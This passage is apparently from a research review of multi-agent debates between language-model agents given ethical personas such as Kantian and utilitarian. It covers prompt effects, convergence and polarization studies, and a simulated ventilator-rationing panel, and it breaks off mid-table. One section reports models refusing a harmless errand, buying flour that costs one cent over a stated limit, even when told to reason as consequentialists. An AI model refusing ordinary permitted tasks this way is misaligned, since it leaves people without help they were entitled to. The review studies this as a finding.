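Bans on certain arguments are harder to judge because they look like part of the theory. The persona files for one set of ventilator panels list forbidden moves, which can keep an agent from slipping back into the model's usual mixture of theories. But a Kantian's duty to help others can count in favor of a transfer. An agent that may not mention lives saved can't make that argument, so it will sound more opposed to the utilitarian than many Kantian philosophers would.

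Psychologists call cues that let a subject guess what result the experimenter expects *demand characteristics*. A student who guesses that a study is about conformity might go along with the group to be helpful, or resist it to look independent. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), which describes a tool for giving psychological questionnaires to language models, likens this effect to models' sensitivity to wording. The same model's answers could range from libertarian to authoritarian depending on what the user seemed to expect.

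Ordering an agent never to yield specifies the result outright, but subtler wording can also push agents toward opposition. Calling the exchange a "debate" and the other agent an "opponent" suggests that agreement would be a failure. Asking for a new stance score after every round suggests that the score should change.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes a design that could test for such cues. Some prompts name the psychology experiment, while "blind" prompts present the same task as a routine exercise. The design also replaces textbook material with invented content, such as matching strings of symbols instead of comparing the lengths of lines, in case the model has read about the original. Researchers could adapt this design to ethical personas by telling half the pairs that the study is about polarization and the other half that they are reviewing a hospital case.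 If only the informed pairs polarized, they were probably acting out the expected result.

### New vocabulary, same verdict

The simplest instruction only names the theory. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested it on everyday decisions in which following a rule strictly might be silly. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Each of the ten scenarios had six versions, which differed in the size of the exception, and 303 people also answered them. Of the people who saw the one-cent version, 92.3 percent chose to buy the flour.

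Language models usually refused to buy the flour. The researchers then added one sentence telling the model to use a consequentialist framework (judging acts by their outcomes, as utilitarians do), a deontological one (judging them by duties, as Kantians do) or virtue ethics. GPT-4o refused under all three. Its consequentialist answer was that overspending might upset the friend and damage trust. Its deontological answer was that the friend's instruction created a duty, and its virtue ethics answer appealed to integrity.

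The pattern held across the scenarios. Virtue ethics prompts made the models somewhat more flexible, but GPT-4o's refusal rate still differed significantly from the human rate in all but two of the scenario-exception combinations that gave usable answers.

The consequentialist answer is the most telling of the three because it uses the theory's vocabulary to defend a refusal that the theory gives little reason for. Someone comparing outcomes would have to consider that without flour there may be no cake, but this is missing from the answer.

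The answer format could be part of the explanation. The models had to begin with "yes" or "no", so a model that doesn't reason beforehand commits to a verdict before writing anything about consequences. But when DiSorbo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini work through moral reasoning steps before concluding, the average distance between its refusal rates and people's fell only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Training GPT-4o on 50 people's answers and explanations for a scenario helped more, reducing its distance from 42.6 to 15.9 points.

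If the same thing happens with paired agents, a utilitarian and a Kantian could both hold the model's default verdict and still cite conflicting principles throughout the transcript. A reader would see a philosophical dispute between agents whose stances were nearly identical.

That is a conjecture, because these agents worked alone and answered once. An opponent might have pointed out the missing cake, and the model might then have changed its answer. The scenarios also put an explicit rule in the prompt, which models are strongly trained to follow, whereas the doctor in the ventilator case has no such rule. The study compared the agents' answers with ordinary people's decisions rather than with a benchmark for each theory.

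Describing an ethical theory's principles should affect an agent's behavior more than naming the theory, if the description is concrete. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) gave agents personas based on learning styles and had them play three investigation games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft. They measured how well each persona's pattern of behavior carried over from one game to another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

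One persona preferred learning through "conversation" and "discussion". When the researchers replaced those words with abstract phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", its consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01. A second persona, which examined every available source once, is better evidence because it was more consistent to begin with. Its consistency fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite.

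By analogy, "respect human dignity" may give a Kantian agent little guidance, while "ask whether the first patient agreed to the risk of losing the machine" gives it a specific question to answer. But an instruction like "object whenever a doctor disconnects a patient" is too concrete, because it fixes the agent's answer without using the theory. It seems safer to specify the questions an agent should ask than its answers.

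### Tone changes how much agents say they agree

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) varied tone directly. The study used 50 political and social opinion questions and did not involve ethical theories. Two or three agents first answered independently, then replied to each other. At each turn, they were given a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a neutral instruction, or a hostile instruction to stress-test positions. With each reply, the agent also reported how much it agreed with the argument it was answering.

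Under friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of replies, depending on the models in the group. Under hostile instructions, they did so in 9.5 to 19.3 percent. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the agents' own ratings mostly rated them the same way, so the text of the replies had changed too. Yet in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons, an agent's last answer to the original question was the same as its first.

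A choice between fixed options could miss smaller shifts like the one Qian found. After pushback, the model Qwen3.8-27B usually went from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" when rating its own earlier position. The tone also varied from turn to turn, so the results don't show the effect of consistently hostile debate. Still, telling a Kantian agent to be combative will probably make the transcript combative, whether or not the verdict changes.

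### A debate scripted to stay opposed

In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used an early moral debate between models to test how firmly four models of the time (ChatGPT, Gemini, Ernie and ChatGLM) held their moral choices. The debate shows how instructions to rebut and never yield can affect a result. They did not assign the models ethical theories. The model under test read one of 472 scenarios in Chinese, chose between two options and rated how firmly it held its choice from 1 to 3.

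A second model then had to defend the other option. Its prompt set its firmness at "3 out of 3" and instructed it to stand by that option. In the next round, the prompts instructed both models to rebut each other as forcefully as possible and included the line "Stick to your initial choice and do not change your position." At the end, the model under test had to step out of the debate mindset and choose again.

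Among choices that a model had first rated 3, ChatGPT and Gemini kept 98 percent, Ernie kept 96 percent and ChatGLM kept 53 percent. The three high rates may reflect the debate setup rather than conviction, because the models had read an order to keep their positions and had then written a forceful defense of them. The final question invited them to reconsider, which makes it a better measure than a score taken in the middle of the debate, but the order and the defense were still in the conversation. Liu and colleagues ran no version without the order. Even if the order made no difference, these rates would show stability rather than entrenchment, which would require a model to become firmer or more extreme.

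ChatGLM's changes are more informative because they went against the instructions, but some were probably noise. In a separate test with no debate, ChatGLM gave the same option three times in a row in only 56 percent of scenarios. With two options, that means any two of its answers matched about 71 percent of the time. The debate may have had some effect, but many of the changes could have happened without it.

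Another problem is that a model's chosen option can contradict its argument. In one published exchange, a lawyer has found evidence of a client's guilt and can withhold it (option A) or disclose it (option B). ChatGLM first chose A but argued for disclosure. After the debate, it chose B but argued for withholding, in nearly the same words as its opponent. Its position did change, but the chosen letters show the change in the wrong direction.

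### Instructions about belief and bias

Studies that vary an instruction are better evidence of its effect than studies that keep it fixed. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025) wrote statements into an agent's prompt as a "belief box", gave each statement a strength from 1 to 5, and set the agent's open-mindedness on the same scale. They tested three models (Llama-3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini) on 46 disputes about whether a professional had broken an ethical rule. These are applied ethics cases and don't name any ethical theories.

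When an agent met an argument against its belief, it changed its mind more often at higher levels of open-mindedness. That is close to what the prompts asked for. The researchers describe belief change with a simple rule,

$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

where $v$ is the old strength of the belief, $v'$ is the new one, $a$ is the force of the argument and $\lambda$ is open-mindedness, between 0 and 1. An argument with a force of −2 would lower a belief from 5 to 3 in a fully open-minded agent, and from 5 to 4.5 in one with $\lambda = 0.25$. The prompts asked the models to predict the outcome of this rule. The result therefore confirms that models can follow an instruction about how easily to change their minds, which is useful to know, but it doesn't reveal how easily they would do so otherwise.

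The instruction also had limits. At the highest setting, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 rated themselves similarly open-minded on a personality questionnaire, at 53 and 56 out of 100. In four-round debates against a single opponent at that setting, Phi-4 agents changed their belief 35 percent of the time, Llama-3.3 agents 15 percent, and GPT-4o-mini agents never. All the agents were defending the side that had won the original dispute, so some of this resistance may have been justified.

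Bilgin and colleagues also varied the beliefs of an agent that was trying to persuade another. In all three models, agents that strongly believed what they were arguing were more persuasive than agents that weakly believed it. Agents whose belief box contradicted their argument did worse, and in two of the three models a stronger contrary belief made them even less persuasive. Agents with an empty belief box were less persuasive than weak believers in Llama-3.3 but more persuasive in Phi-4.

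Strong belief statements may therefore make a utilitarian agent and a Kantian agent both harder to persuade and better at persuading each other.

An instruction to be biased should produce opposition more directly. Yang (2026) tested this in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* with five frontier models, whose agents held opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. The agents formed two communities, one starting low and the other high. The final gap between the communities was 38 to 55 percent of the original by default, and 102 to 109 percent with a confirmation-bias instruction. A 40-point gap would thus shrink to 15 to 22 points by default, but grow to 41 to 44 with the instruction.

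The instruction stopped nearly all convergence but widened the gap only slightly. A researcher who ran only the biased version would find lasting disagreement and might think it was a natural feature of the agents.

Confirmation-bias instructions don't always have this effect. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and political ideology for ten rounds, using three small open models. Thirteen agents in each group had the line "Like humans, you have confirmation bias" in their prompts, along with a statement that they would more readily believe information supporting their views. The groups still converged, losing an average of 70 to 86 percent of the variance in their stances, depending on who could read whom. The same agents working alone lost 44 percent. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent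 that still took a side took the same side.

Fadel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much the sentence slowed convergence, because no group went without it. Several differences could explain why these groups converged and Yang's did not. Twelve of the 25 agents had no bias instruction, the models were much smaller, and every agent was also told that it could change its belief or keep it.

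Another instruction in the same study may have mattered more. In round 1 only, the prompts required agents with a strong assigned stance to argue forcefully and make no concessions. Among agents working alone, variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315 between rounds 1 and 2 and then stayed almost level. The models' own leanings could also have caused the drop, but its timing suggests that the instruction produced some of the initial disagreement.

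Firm personas can also fail when agents talk to each other. In the electric vehicle study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, agents with committed personas all stayed on their assigned side when they heard from no other agents, but in two of the five models some switched sides during discussion.

### What a neutral instruction would look like

A neutral instruction would state the theory and the task and leave the outcome open. For the ventilator case it might read:

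> Reason about this case as a follower of Kantian ethics. Say what the doctor should do, how sure you are, and which facts would change your answer. Other people may comment on the case. Consider whether their points matter under Kantian ethics, then give the answer you think it best supports.

The utilitarian's version would differ only in the name of the theory. Neither version mentions a debate, an opponent or a winner, and neither contains an instruction to agree. The agent can change its verdict, but only for reasons that count under its theory.

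Even this wording could favor one outcome, because models may lean toward agreement by default. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports 362 debates between agents running on a small Llama model, with a neutral moderator and no instruction to seek consensus. After three rounds, the agents' final positions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.88, where higher scores mean more similar. This is an imperfect measure of agreement, since "the doctor may move the machine" and "the doctor may not move the machine" can score as similar even though they contradict each other. But if the lean is real, a debate with no adversarial instructions would still be biased toward agreement. One could then argue that a mild instruction to defend one's theory corrects for that bias.

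It would be better to test that instruction than to assume it restores the balance. A researcher could start from the neutral text and add one layer at a time: a hostile tone, then an instruction to rebut, then an instruction never to yield. In an invented example, if the final gap between the agents were 0.9 with the neutral text, 1.0 with the hostile tone and 1.6 once the agents could not yield, most of the increase would have come from the last instruction. A full experiment would also try other combinations of layers, since a hostile tone might matter more when an agent also has to rebut.

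Each version of the instruction needs several wordings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which examines psychological tests of language models, cites accuracy varying by up to 76 percentage points after changes as trivial as extra spaces, punctuation or the order of examples. If two paraphrases of the neutral instruction differ from each other as much as the neutral and hostile versions do, the experiment has measured sensitivity to wording.

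No persona instruction is neutral. A model told to reason as a Kantian is expected to be recognizably Kantian, and if it answered exactly as it does by default, it would seem not to have followed the instruction. Some distance between the agents at the start is therefore part of the design. But this doesn't explain why the distance should grow, and the solo baseline and no-discussion control already account for whatever the instruction does by itself.

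An instruction to be Kantian might work as an instruction to be *unlike the utilitarian* once a utilitarian appears in the transcript. A researcher could check this by showing the Kantian agent the same arguments twice, once labeled "utilitarian" and once unlabeled. If the agent becomes more extreme only with the label, it is reacting to the rival's identity rather than the arguments.

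## Whether opposed agents move apart, hold or converge over rounds

When two agents start out opposed, rounds of discussion usually bring them closer or leave them roughly where they were. The gap sometimes grows, but in the clearest example it would have grown more if the agents had never talked. Nearly all the evidence concerns policy, political and factual questions, so applying it to utilitarian and Kantian agents is an extrapolation.

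The most useful experiment is again the electric vehicle study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, who ran the same discussion with each of six models. All ten agents in a run were copies of one model, and each wrote its statement after reading all the statements from the previous round. Stances range from −1 (strongly against subsidies) to +1 (strongly in favor).

### Ten committed agents

In the version most like a debate between rival theories, five agents had personas strongly in favor of subsidies and five had personas strongly against them. One was a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity, and another was the head of a taxpayers' union who opposed large public spending on principle. The agents in all five tested models kept their sides without discussion, but discussion affected the models very differently:

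| Model | Dispersion without discussion | Dispersion after discussion | Still on assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

The distance between two equal camps is at most twice the dispersion. The claude-opus-5 camps therefore ended no more than 0.36 apart on a 2-unit scale, while the gpt-4.1 camps could have been up to 1.5 apart.

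Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report in an appendix that only 20 percent of the claude-opus-5 agents crossed the midpoint, so the 60 percent figure does not mean that 40 percent switched sides. The other 20 percent presumably finished at exactly zero, which also counts as losing a side. These agents moved by an average of 0.51 during discussion and 0.26 without it, so about half of the movement may not have been caused by the other agents.

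In the table, only the gemini-3.7-flash camps ended further apart with discussion than without. The difference is small and comes from three runs with discussion and three without. It could also come from writing statements, which agents in the control didn't do. The comparison would be worth repeating with more runs.

### Did both camps move outward?

The gpt-4.1 result looks more dramatic because its pro-subsidy camp moved from +0.67 to +0.91. Mutual polarization would require the anti-subsidy camp to have moved outward too. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues don't report that camp's average, but their other figures limit how far it can have moved.

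The ten agents moved an average of 0.16 each, in one direction or the other. The five supporters moved at least 0.24 on average. If the five opponents moved an average of $d$, then

$$\frac{5(0.24) + 5d}{10} \le 0.16, \quad \text{so} \quad d \le 0.08.$$

Rounding could raise this limit to about 0.1. The dispersion also suggests that the opponents softened slightly, if they started about as far from the middle as the supporters did, at roughly −0.67. If the camps were at most 1.5 apart and the supporters were at +0.91, the opponents' average was no lower than −0.59.

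So this was one-sided hardening at most, and the higher dispersion in the control suggests that discussion may not have caused even that.

### Group labels and the missing control

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also used a milder set of ten personas, with stances spread evenly from −0.8 to +0.8. In one condition, they sorted these agents into labeled groups by initial stance. The dispersion of the gpt-4.1 agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58, and the researchers call group identity the strongest factor they tested. The table below gives the final dispersion for every model, all of which started at 0.47. Some of the control figures are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

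| Model | No discussion, no labels | Discussion, no labels | Discussion with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The gpt-4.1 discussions ended at a dispersion of 0.58 with labels and 0.34 without, so labels clearly changed the outcome. But agents with neither labels nor discussion reached 0.60. The rise to 0.58 therefore doesn't show that labeled agents drove each other apart.

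The experiment lacks a matched control in which agents have labels but no discussion. If the gpt-4.1 agents in that control reached 0.80, labels alone would be moving agents apart, and discussion would still be bringing them closer together. If they reached 0.58, discussion among labeled agents would have no net effect. There would be good evidence that discussion between labeled rivals widens the gap only if the control agents finished well below 0.58.

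Even then, the cause would be unclear, because the label condition simultaneously gave agents labels, described each group's position in words, made agents weigh their own group more heavily, and let them change groups. A researcher studying a Kantian agent and a utilitarian agent would want to add these changes one at a time, since naming the theories is a much milder change than telling agents to favor their own side.

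The claude-sonnet-5 agents ended up nearly agreeing when left alone, disagreed more after discussion, and disagreed most after discussion with labels. Disagreement in that last condition was 0.47, the same as at the start, so meeting opponents seems to have helped the agents keep their differences but did not increase them.

Discussion also didn't create disagreement when all the agents started at zero with personas that favored neither side. Every model's agents stayed close together for 30 rounds.

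### Three simple formulas

Researchers often summarize exchanges like these with formulas from the study of human opinion. In the formulas below, $x_i(t)$ is the stance of agent $i$ after round $t$.

The simplest is averaging, also called the DeGroot model. Each agent's next stance is a weighted average of everyone's current stances, including its own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each agent. Suppose a utilitarian starts at +0.5 on the ventilator question and a Kantian at −0.5, and each gives its own stance a weight of 0.8 and the other's 0.2. After one round they are at ±0.3, after two at ±0.18, and over further rounds both approach zero.

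Anchored averaging, or the Friedkin–Johnsen model, adds a pull back to the agent's own starting point:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-a)\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + a\, x_i(0)$$

With an anchor weight $a$ of 0.25, the same two agents settle at about ±0.23. They compromise but never fully agree.

In the third formula, the agents ignore each other and move toward a common point $b$:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-p)\, x_i(t) + p\, b$$

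If $b$ is +0.3 and $p$ is 0.4, the utilitarian moves to +0.42 and the Kantian to −0.18 in the first round. Both then approach +0.3, so the Kantian ends up on the utilitarian's side without being persuaded.

None of these formulas can produce mutual polarization. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, and a pull toward a common point always shrinks the gap between the agents. To widen the gap, a formula needs something else, such as a push toward the ends of the scale.

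Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues included a push toward the poles among the formulas they fitted to the milder personas. Anchored averaging fitted best for gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5. For gemini-3.7-flash, a pull toward a common point at −0.29 usually fitted best. The push fitted best only for claude-sonnet-5, whose dispersion nevertheless fell from 0.47 to 0.36.

That last fit is weak. When the researchers used it to predict whole claude-sonnet-5 discussions from the starting stances, the typical error was 0.235, compared with 0.264 for assuming that no agent moves. For claude-opus-5, anchored averaging cut the same error from 0.353 to 0.127. On a second topic, the four-day work week, anchored averaging was the best fit for claude-sonnet-5 too.

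Which formula fits can also depend on the prompt. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), plain averaging fitted almost perfectly when the prompt left out the agents' initial beliefs. In the anchored version, the prompt allowed agents to take those beliefs into account. An ethical persona would probably act as an anchor in the same way, since the instruction to be a Kantian is in the model's input for every reply.

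Averaging and a common pull both bring agents together, so they can look identical in a single debate. Changing the starting stances distinguishes the two effects. If the two agents in the averaging example started at +0.9 and −0.1 instead, they would meet at +0.4, but agents under a common pull would still end up at +0.3.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) compared these mechanisms across discussions among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Adding a pull toward a common point reduced the error in predicting the group's average stance by up to 88 percent. This test favors the pull, because averaging often leaves the group's mean almost unchanged and so can't explain a whole group shifting in one direction. But the groups did shift, toward a point that depended on the model and the topic.

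### The pull toward the model's default

The common point may be the answer the model gives without a persona. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found evidence for this in older models, including GPT-3.5. They had Republican and Democratic agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American," represented the model's default.

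The third agent hardly moved, while the partisans moved toward it. It leaned Democratic on three of the topics, and the Republican made most of the concessions on those. It had no clear lean on illegal immigration, and the partisans moved toward the middle. The partisans followed the same pattern when the researchers removed the third agent, so they weren't simply deferring to a neutral participant.

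One could defend this convergence on the grounds that a model's default may be its best judgement. If so, agents that move toward it are responding to the better arguments, which would be good on a topic like climate change.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the role of the default more directly by changing it. They trained the model Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers from a partisan agent, then reran debates with the original personas. After Republican training, all the agents became less concerned about climate change and more concerned about illegal immigration. Since the personas hadn't changed, the shift must have come from the model. The agents followed the default even when training moved it away from the scientific evidence, which is hard to explain as a response to better arguments.

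Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much of the movement came from the default and how much from the other agent. Pairs of agents discussed 12 statements for five rounds, starting from every combination of five stances. The statements ranged from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi, and included a few philosophical ones, such as whether humans have free will. Leaving out some smaller terms, the researchers modeled each agent's shift as

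$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta\,(b - x_i)$$

where $x_j$ is the other agent's stance and $b$ is the point toward which the model tends on that topic. A large $\alpha$ means that agents respond to each other, and a large $\beta$ means that they drift toward the model's own position. Both effects faded quickly over the rounds.

The agents moved closer together in five of the six models, mostly in the first round. In Grok 4.1, the distance between them stayed about the same. The pull toward $b$ was generally the strongest influence, and $b$ was often close to the answer the model gave without a persona. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, the two most capable models tested, interaction between the agents had at least as much influence as the pull toward $b$. But agents in those two models also moved the least overall, so this doesn't mean they were especially open to persuasion.

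Some of the convergence had nothing to do with the topic. With one model, agents discussing music drifted toward agreeing that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky, and also toward agreeing that he is not. A researcher who only asks "May the doctor move the ventilator?" could mistake the same tendency to agree for a shift toward utilitarianism. Also asking whether it would be wrong to move the ventilator would reveal the tendency.

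If ethical personas behave similarly, the agent whose theory is further from the model's default will usually concede more. Suppose the default on the ventilator question is −0.2. A utilitarian that starts at +0.5 is 0.7 away from it, while a Kantian that starts at −0.5 is only 0.3 away. A reader of the transcript might conclude that the Kantian had the stronger arguments. To check, a researcher could record the default before the debate and add a second case where the default favors the utilitarian. If the winner changes with the default, the arguments probably weren't decisive.

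### Similar words, different stances

The word "attractor" appears in much of this work, but its meaning varies. Brockers and colleagues use it to mean a stance, while Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use it mainly to mean a way of talking. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent assigned to support a statement and one to oppose it. When both agents ran on the same model, their late replies settled into a style typical of that model.

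When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24 percent more similar in meaning and style than the replies they gave when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano changed most and Claude Haiku 4.5 least, and Claude's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

The agents reported their stances on a questionnaire after every turn, and how those stances changed varied by model. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to soften their stances whether they were assigned to support or oppose a statement. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, while Grok agents kept strongly supportive stances throughout. Grok's replies became more similar to its partners' even though the two sides still disagreed. When neither agent had an assigned side, each model settled at its own typical stance and didn't become steadily more extreme.

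Heated language is also a poor guide to disagreement. On scales from 0 to 1, a model judge rated the replies of Nemotron's agents at 0.84 for both intensity and agreement with each other.

Models can also distort a stance when they put it into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose beliefs are tracked as numbers, so researchers can compare each number with the text meant to express it. GPT models made both sides sound more extreme than their numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly exaggerated negative positions, and Llama 4 Scout shifted everything downward. A utilitarian and a Kantian agent running on a GPT model might therefore each face an opponent that sounds more radical than it is, and a researcher who scored only their statements would overestimate the gap between their beliefs.

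### Agents that already agree

People most reliably become more extreme when they talk with others who share their views. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), human participants in one-sided groups became 0.32 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 3. In groups that included both sides, the change was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

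Language models often fail to reproduce the first half of this pattern. When Taubenfeld and colleagues paired Republican agents with each other, the agents became more moderate and moved toward the model's default. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) also found that views did not harden when two agents from the same party debated alone. One of the two Republicans typically ignored its persona and argued the other side, perhaps because the format called for a debate and nobody else was there to disagree.

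Adding a neutral agent changed this on some topics. Two Republican agents then hardened their positions on illegal immigration, and two Democratic agents hardened theirs on gun violence and abortion. The partisan agents had instructions to influence the neutral one, which gave them a reason to argue more forcefully. These tests used only one model, Llama 3.2, with ten debates per topic.

In the main version, which had one Republican, one Democrat and one neutral agent, Republicans generally moved toward the Democrats, as they had in the 2024 study. But in the Llama debates about gun violence, the gap widened because the Republican started out fairly favorable to gun control and then turned increasingly against it, while the Democrat's position stayed the same. The Republican may have been moving toward its persona after expressing it only weakly at first.

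*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test of group polarization, modeled on a classic experiment with people. Four agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and discussed a question until they agreed. If the human pattern held, their average would rise above its starting value of 1.5. Across 24 setups using three models, the average fell by 0.09, and in 21 of the setups the group finished between 1 and 2.

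The researchers then added instructions that psychologists' theories predict should increase polarization. Telling agents to say what they really think made the discussions two and a half times as long, but the ratings stayed near the middle. Telling them to treat new arguments as more convincing raised the average by 0.19, but this estimate was too uncertain to establish an effect. Requiring the agents to reach agreement may have limited all of these results, since compromise is the easiest way to finish.

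Groups can converge and become more extreme at the same time. The groups studied by Fadel and colleagues lost more variety than the same agents did alone, and they also finished further from neutral. A strong default on one side would help explain this, but not why discussion increased the loss of variety.

Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of rewording or rearranging the prompts to preserve disagreement. The most successful one removed names, merged near-identical arguments, and accepted a change of stance only if the agent moved the same way after reading the arguments in two different orders. All three mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round.

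In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) found a similar loss in the range of opinions agents expressed. Yao gave seven models 100 open-ended questions, with and without detailed personas. Personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46 percent when agents answered separately, but by only 15 percent in a three-round group discussion. Telling the agents to seek disagreement didn't spread their opinions further than a neutral instruction did. The personas were ordinary people with different backgrounds rather than rivals, so opposed agents might keep more of their differences.

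A panel with several agents per theory can hold varied opinions without being divided. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100-agent societies. Societies with more varied personalities had more widely spread opinions but were less separated into camps that mostly heard from their own side. Measuring only the spread of opinions would have made these better-connected societies look more polarized.

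### Model, topic or instruction?

Differences between language models explain much of the conflict between these results. In experiments by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, committed agents with the same protocol, personas and questions ended with dispersions from 0.18 to 0.75, depending on the model. The age of the model doesn't account for this, since gpt-4.1 and claude-sonnet-4-5, both released in 2025, were near opposite ends of the range for the milder personas.

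Topic also matters, though it mattered less in that study. The dispersion of the gpt-4.1 agents fell to 0.21 when they discussed a four-day work week, compared with 0.34 for electric vehicles, but the models that disagreed most on one topic generally disagreed most on the other. Both topics were economic policies, however. Brockers and colleagues covered a wider range and found that agents converged near the end of the scale on questions with a scientific consensus and closer to the middle on matters of taste. If a model has a firm default position on lying but not on allocating ventilators, the same two ethical personas could behave differently on each.

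The effect of a persona instruction depends on the model that receives it. The gpt-4.1 agents ended at 0.75 with committed personas and 0.34 with milder ones, partly because the committed agents started further apart. But the claude-opus-5 agents ended at 0.18 with committed personas and 0.16 with milder ones, so discussion erased nearly all of the extra commitment.

An agent can also fail to take on its persona. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents drafted constitutions together, and one was supposed to play an adversary called the Hegemon. In two of the six model families, the Hegemon agreed with everyone from the start. That would look like convergence in a transcript, even though the agent never held an opposing stance. Checking its solo answers before the discussion would reveal the problem.

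In other studies, agents held their positions more firmly. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated policy advisers rarely reversed themselves, and discussion tended to strengthen their initial leanings. This finding comes from reading selected transcripts, so some of the strengthening could be a change in wording rather than in position. Most models in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) also kept their assigned sides through five turns of ordinary debate.

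Part of this disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure stance. An agent that softens from +0.7 to +0.2 would count as stable in a study that recorded only which side it took, but as converging in one that used a scale. Studies can also miss a large shift if they start measuring too late. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), two political coalitions moved toward neutrality on nuclear energy more abruptly than anchored averaging predicts. Brockers and colleagues saw most of the movement in the first round. A researcher who first measures the utilitarian and the Kantian after they have read each other's opening statements could miss most of the change and conclude that neither had moved.

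## Debates between agents assigned ethical theories

The fullest published example of ethical personas arguing over one case is a pair of simulated ethics committees from 2025 that discussed how to ration ventilators. One committee included a Kantian and a consequentialist, which in this case reasoned much like a utilitarian. The two ended up voting for similar policies, so their votes show no sign of mutual polarization. But each committee met only once, and nobody recorded what its members would have said alone.

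### Two ventilator panels

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, describes ADEPT, the program that ran these committees. In the scenario, a hospital network in England expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours and has 32 machines. Six agents choose between four policies, all of which rank patients by their odds of short-term survival:

- Under the *withdrawal policy*, a triage committee reassesses patients every 48 hours and can give away the machine of anyone whose score has worsened too far.
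- Under the *lottery*, patients who tie for the last machine draw lots, with an extra ticket for front-line health staff and people from the most deprived areas.
- Under the *no-withdrawal policy*, patients who get a machine keep it unless treatment becomes futile.
- Under the *essential-worker policy*, essential workers get an extra point, and the committee can withdraw machines as in the first policy.

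Every agent ran on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The agents gave opening statements and then rebuttals, and each prompt included the discussion so far. Finally, they voted by secret ballot and explained their votes. The consequentialist, a virtue ethicist, an intensive care nurse and a disability-rights advocate sat on both panels. The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. For the second, Zohny replaced those two with a Kantian and a legal adviser.

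Zohny wrote a file for each persona with its central principle, theoretical approach, typical questions and criteria for deciding. A field called "deliberation style" sets the persona's tone and way of arguing, and another lists "forbidden moves". The Kantian may not treat consequences as decisive or trade one person's rights for another's gain. The consequentialist may not appeal to rights unless it can justify them by their consequences.

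Unlike the debate scripts of Liu and colleagues, the specifications in the paper don't prohibit agents from yielding, but the forbidden moves restrict how they can yield. If the consequentialist comes to agree with the Kantian, it has to give a reason about outcomes, because its file rules out the Kantian's reasons. The transcript alone may therefore not show whether the agent gave in to the group or reasoned faithfully, since it would argue from outcomes in both cases.

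### Three changed votes

Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but with different supporters.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive care nurse | Withdrawal | Lottery |
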